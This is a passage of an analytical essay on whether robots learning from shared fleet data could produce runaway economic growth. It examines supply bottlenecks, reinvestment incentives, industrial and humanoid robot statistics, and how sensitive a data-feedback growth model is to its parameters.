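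But cheaper robots alone would not have this effect. In Binder's model, with plants staffed around the clock, making robots and computing free raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year, because buildings, machine tools and power stations cost as much as before. The growth rate doubles only if the whole set of machines becomes cheaper. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment whose cost has fallen little with cumulative production could hold back the rest.

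The same figures give an idea of how much faster growth would be with better control models. When robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate is 0.46 instead of 0.79. Over that range, each 1% fall in the cost of replacing labour raises the growth rate by about 0.23%. If better software only let each robot do more work, the production exponent γ would therefore be at most about 0.23, and it would keep falling as labour became cheaper. With β at 0.1, b would be only about 0.02, and the fleet would have to double more than 40 times before data doubled its growth rate.

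γ would be higher if better control models made whole factories faster. In the two-industry example, making every machine 10% faster raises growth from 50% to about 54% a year, so γ is about 0.85. Capability could also matter more before the economy is fully automated, when it determines which jobs robots can do at all. Fleet data might therefore do more to start self-reproduction than to speed it up afterwards.

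Forethought also extrapolates hardware learning to the limit set by energy from sunlight, about 100 trillion humanoids. In the middle case, the number of robots would by then double every few hours. This calculation extends learning curves from ordinary industries over a billionfold increase in production, so it is stronger evidence that learning could have a large effect than that robots could double that quickly. Forethought separately uses animals as a guide to the limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, but animals don't need to build power stations to reproduce.

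### Minerals and energy

Growth on this scale would force miners to use poorer ores. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and mines for iron and most other ores about 1.5 times as much. Because mining is a small part of the supply chain, the extra equipment would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

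Copper could become a harder problem later. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines means mining roughly as much again as in all of history. In an economy ten times today's size, ore would contain about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder replies that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable carrying the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

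Oil would run short much sooner. Building the equipment for an economy five times today's size would take an estimated 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion remain recoverable with current technology. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

An economy that used only electricity would grow more slowly, because solar farms and nuclear plants need more capital. At projected 2030 costs and ignoring construction delays, the growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power (a doubling time of about 1.4 years) and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage (about 1.5 years). In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high for a grid that relies on solar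 alone.

Another reader suggested that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that investors could make up for slow construction by building more plants at once. But he had not studied chips separately, and a small industry can still limit growth if extra money can't speed it up.

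### Tasks that resist automation

The von Neumann growth rate applies only if the economy makes every input it needs. Suppose each new machine in the two-industry economy needs a day's work from a human inspector. If 1,000 inspectors each work 200 days a year, they can approve 200,000 machines annually. The number of machines grows exponentially until production reaches that level and linearly afterwards, even if the mills make more steel.

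The inspectors' work is inside the supply chain, so Binder's earlier point that childcare and similar services do not hold back factories doesn't apply to it. His other reply is that workers could move from automated jobs into inspection. That would delay the limit, but growth could continue only if robots learned to inspect the machines before the economy reached it.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists the speed of automation, physical bottlenecks and the strictness of AI regulation among the main open questions. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not prevent it, because places that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that banned them. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals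 very little about how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder assumes full automation and calculates what would follow.

### Who would pay for the next robots

An economy that could double every year might not, because people may choose to reinvest less than that requires. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the output, since people's demand for goods grows slowly. Binder argues that competition would keep investment high. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, then after two years one that reinvests everything will have about twice the output of one that reinvests half. Lower savings also slow the transition less than one might expect. With 30% of income saved, about today's rate, energy output would double in 3.8 years, not counting construction delays, compared with 2.4 years at the highest savings rates.

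That argument works better for governments in an arms race than for companies, which invest only if they expect a profit. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes whether automation can pay for its own expansion from what machines can technically do. In its theory, whether automation can pay for its expansion depends on how much the economy produces and how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital.

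A robot fleet that pays for its own expansion can keep growing at the same rate only if its costs fall about as fast as the price of the work it sells. With the costs and wages from the earlier payback example, a fleet of Digits doubles in about 1.4 years if the owner spends all the earnings on more robots and one fifth of the fleet wears out each year. If competition from other robots halves the value of the labour the Digits replace while costs stay the same, doubling takes about ten years. If the robot's price and running costs halve too, the doubling time returns to 1.4 years.

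## What existing robot numbers can and cannot calibrate

The blow-up formula needs the fleet's current growth rate, and the main source for real rates is the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reports about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year, up 11%. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

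At 9% a year, the stock doubles in about eight years, compared with the six years Forethought gave for the most recent doubling. The forecasts don't show acceleration either, with installations growing by 9% in 2026 and by about 7% a year from then until 2029.

### How the federation counts robots

The figure of 5 million is an estimate, because nobody counts the robots actually at work. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the federation assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years, so it calculates the stock by adding up the last 12 years of installations. The exception is Japan, where the national association calculates its own figure.

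The federation's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives a stock of 4.66 million robots for 2024. Growth of 9% brings that to 5.08 million in 2025. Adding the 603,000 robots installed that year to the 2024 stock would give 5.26 million, so the estimate must exclude roughly 180,000 older robots, some of which may still be in use.

Müller notes that a study from 2000 suggested a service life closer to 15 years, while recent low-cost robots may last less than five. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that installations rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, an average of about 9% a year. If installations had always grown at exactly that rate, assuming a 15-year life would raise the estimated stock by about 13%, and assuming a five-year life would cut it by 46%. The stock would grow 9% a year in every case, so its growth rate is more reliable than its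 level.

The industrial count leaves out machines built into other equipment, such as automated storage systems. It also leaves out mobile robots without arms, which count as service robots. If a mobile robot has an arm, the arm appears in the industrial statistics and the base in the service statistics, so adding the two totals counts some machines twice. The companion volume on service robots, *World Robotics 2025* by Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025), excludes military robots, most drones and self-driving passenger vehicles. Waymo's cars, which have supplied some of the best evidence on fleet data, are therefore in neither count.

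### Production by type of robot

Denain and Rivière estimated production for five types of robot in their study for Epoch AI. The last column gives the federation's nearest figure for 2025.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of production | Nearest federation figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 7,000 sold |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | – |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 603,000 industrial robots installed |
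| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 34.2 million consumer robots sold |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Mostly excluded |

The two sources roughly agree on established products but not on humanoids. The figure of 7,000 comes from the federation's own release on service robots, which LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reprints. The research firm Interact Analysis puts production even higher, at over 20,000, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026).

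Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The federation's 7,000 covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial and professional use. It excludes consumer and military models, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The federation also counted sales, whereas the other two counts cover production, which includes unsold robots.

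Some manufacturers may also be missing from the federation's count. The federation invited humanoid suppliers to report their 2025 figures in a new survey, and its service-robot statistics cover 238 suppliers without adjustment for the rest of the industry. Interact Analysis credits the Chinese makers Unitree and AgiBot with more than 5,000 deliveries each, which together exceed the federation's total. Many of those robots were presumably left out because they were too short, sold to consumers or never reported.

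The federation's statements about buyers are hard to reconcile. Its release says the 7,000 robots are intended for uses "beyond R&D and entertainment". But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted to generate training data. She also said that carmakers had at most a few dozen humanoids in their plants. The release may describe intended uses, while Bieller described actual ones. Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly small trials.

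### Why the stock of industrial robots is not R

In the growth model, R is the number of robots whose recordings improve a shared control model. By the federation's definition, an industrial robot follows a task program, which is instructions for one specific task. A welding arm that repeats the same path for 12 years may never add a recording to any training data, and a better control model elsewhere would not change its movements.

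Some industrial arms, such as Amazon's parcel-sorting arms, learn from shared data, but the statistics don't count them separately. Even a count of learning robots would be too broad if their makers didn't share recordings with each other, because each company would then have its own R.

The mixture can also create a false impression of feedback. Suppose 50,000 of 5 million robots learn from shared data and double in number every year only because of government subsidies, while the others grow at 9%. The growth rate of the total rises from 10% in the first year to 18% in the fifth because the faster-growing group becomes a larger share of the total, even though neither group's growth rate changes.

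### How much data humanoids could record

Humanoids are closer to the robots in the growth model because their makers mostly intend to control them with learned models. No one publishes how many hours of usable recordings humanoids produce, so the hours in the table are a robot count multiplied by three assumed values.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids from 2025 | 7,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
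| Share doing work that someone records | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Hours per robot per year | 500 | 1,360 | 2,000 |
| Share of those hours useful for training | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Usable hours per year | 17,500 | 220,000 | 10 million |

The middle case uses Epoch's count, Interact Analysis's 10% and the yearly pace of the Figure robot at BMW. The high case includes robots that companies bought to collect data. The shares of useful hours are guesses. All three cases treat the robots sold or produced in 2025 as if they worked for a full year.

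The middle estimate is about 60 times the largest open robot dataset (3,500 hours) and twice the 100,000 hours that people recorded for Xiaomi with handheld grippers, but less than half of the 500,000 hours used to train Generalist AI's GEN-1. The research firm SAG expects manufacturers to ship 60,000 humanoids in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. That many robots would raise the middle estimate to about 800,000 hours a year.

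No single model would receive all of this data. A company that already had 500,000 hours of data and owned a quarter of the humanoids would add 54,000 hours a year in the middle case. If β = 0.1 and an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of human data, its model's capability would rise by about 1%, compared with about 20% in the high case. Most of this difference comes from the amount and quality of recorded work, since estimates of the number of humanoids differ by less than a factor of three.

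A small share of industrial arms could supply more usable data than the humanoids. If one arm in a thousand sent data to a shared model, worked 4,000 hours a year and produced usable data for a tenth of that time, those arms would supply 2 million hours of usable data a year, about nine times the middle estimate for humanoids.

### Running the calibration

With b at 0.1, no crowding and no duplicate data, the time to blow-up depends only on the starting growth rate:

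| Starting growth rate | Years until blow-up |
|---|---|
| 9% a year, as for the stock of industrial robots | 128 |
| Doubling every year | 16 |
| Doubling every six months, as for humanoid production | 8 |

The 128-year figure is not a forecast, because it assumes a feedback between robots that learn, and the existing stock is mostly arms running fixed programs. It would also be almost impossible to test, because the growth rate on that path rises only from 9.0% to 9.8% in the first ten years. Ordinary swings in demand would hide that change, since installations grew by 0.1% in 2024 and by 11% in 2025. The growth rate would take 64 years to double, and by then the world would have about 10 billion industrial robots.

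The 16-year figure has a different weakness in that its starting rate is an assumption, and learning by robots is not known to have made any fleet double every year for long. Humanoid production has grown even faster, but Denain and Rivière call that trend "probably anomalous". Production started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so its growth is weak evidence of how sales respond to capability.

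Forecasters also expect humanoid growth to slow. SAG expects shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or about 70% a year. According to The Business Times, Bank of America expects them to rise from 90,000 to 1.2 million over the same period, or about 91% a year. Both rates are far below the 300% a year that a six-month doubling time implies. Combining sources can produce a false trend. The federation's 7,000 for 2025 followed by Bank of America's 90,000 for 2026 would look like thirteenfold growth in a year, but the two numbers may not cover the same robots.

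All three dates also depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, such as no delays and no ceiling on capability.

### Which parameter changes the outcome most

The evidence allows wide ranges for the other parameters. The range for b is 0.01 to 0.3, which combines the earlier range for β with a γ between 0.23 and 1. The range for φ, 0.3 to 1, is a guess based on the earlier examples of robots that share sites. The range for θ runs from 0, which means no crowding, to 0.67, the value implied by the Japanese price data (1/1.5, from a demand elasticity of 1.5 and a γ of 1).

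The next table starts with a fleet that doubles in one year, then changes one parameter at a time. Exact exponential growth would make the fleet 32 times as large after five years.

| Case | Years until blow-up | Fleet after five years (start = 1) | Doubling time after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1, φ = 1, θ = 0 | 16 | 64 | 8 months |
| b lowered to 0.01 | 146 | 34 | 12 months |
| b raised to 0.3 | 6 | 1,060 | 2 months |
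| φ lowered to 0.3 | 53 | 38 | 11 months |
| θ raised to 0.05 | 32 | 43 | 10 months |
| θ raised to 0.67 | Never | 7 | 34 months |

The parameter b has the largest effect on the date if there is no crowding, but θ has the largest effect on whether growth runs away. If the three parameters are independent and every value within each range is equally likely, the condition φb > θ holds for about 15% of combinations. The table shows how that share changes when one parameter is fixed.

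| Fixed parameter | Share that runs away at its lowest value | Share that runs away at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1% | 29% |
| φ | 7% | 23% |
| θ | 100% | 0% |

If θ is above 0.3, no values of b and φ within these ranges produce runaway growth. The 15% share depends on where the ranges end, so it is not a probability. Capping θ at 0.3, for example, would raise the share to 34%.

Much of the uncertainty about θ comes from whether robots are treated as a general-purpose workforce, which gives a value of about 0.05, or as machines for a limited set of factory jobs, which gives 0.67. Better statistics on today's robots can't show which value will apply to future robots, because that depends on how many new kinds of work they learn.

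### Why growth rates cannot reveal a feedback

Suppose, despite these problems, that an analyst treats the industrial stock as R and tries to infer the parameters from its growth. On the model's long-run path, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, changes each year by

(θ − φb)/(1 + b)

Process Online's *World robot utilisation up 12%* reports the growth of the stock in 2019. A fall from 12% to 9% over the six years to 2025 means that 1/g rose by about 0.46 a year. Many combinations of parameters give this value:

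| b | φ | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any value | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first row has no data feedback, while the third has strong feedback and stronger crowding. All four rows give the same growth in every year, including about 6.4% in 2035, so collecting more years of growth rates would not distinguish them. A slowdown is therefore not evidence that robots have stopped learning from their data and, as in the earlier mixture of two groups, acceleration is not evidence that they have started.

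The combinations give different predictions if something other than the fleet changes the data stock. If a company bought enough recordings to double its data, a growth rate of 9% would stay the same with b at 0, rise to 9.7% with b at 0.1, and to 11.2% with b at 0.3. But a company that buys data is often hiring salespeople and cutting prices at the same time, which can also raise growth. A cleaner test would be to give an improved control model to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare how many more robots each half orders.
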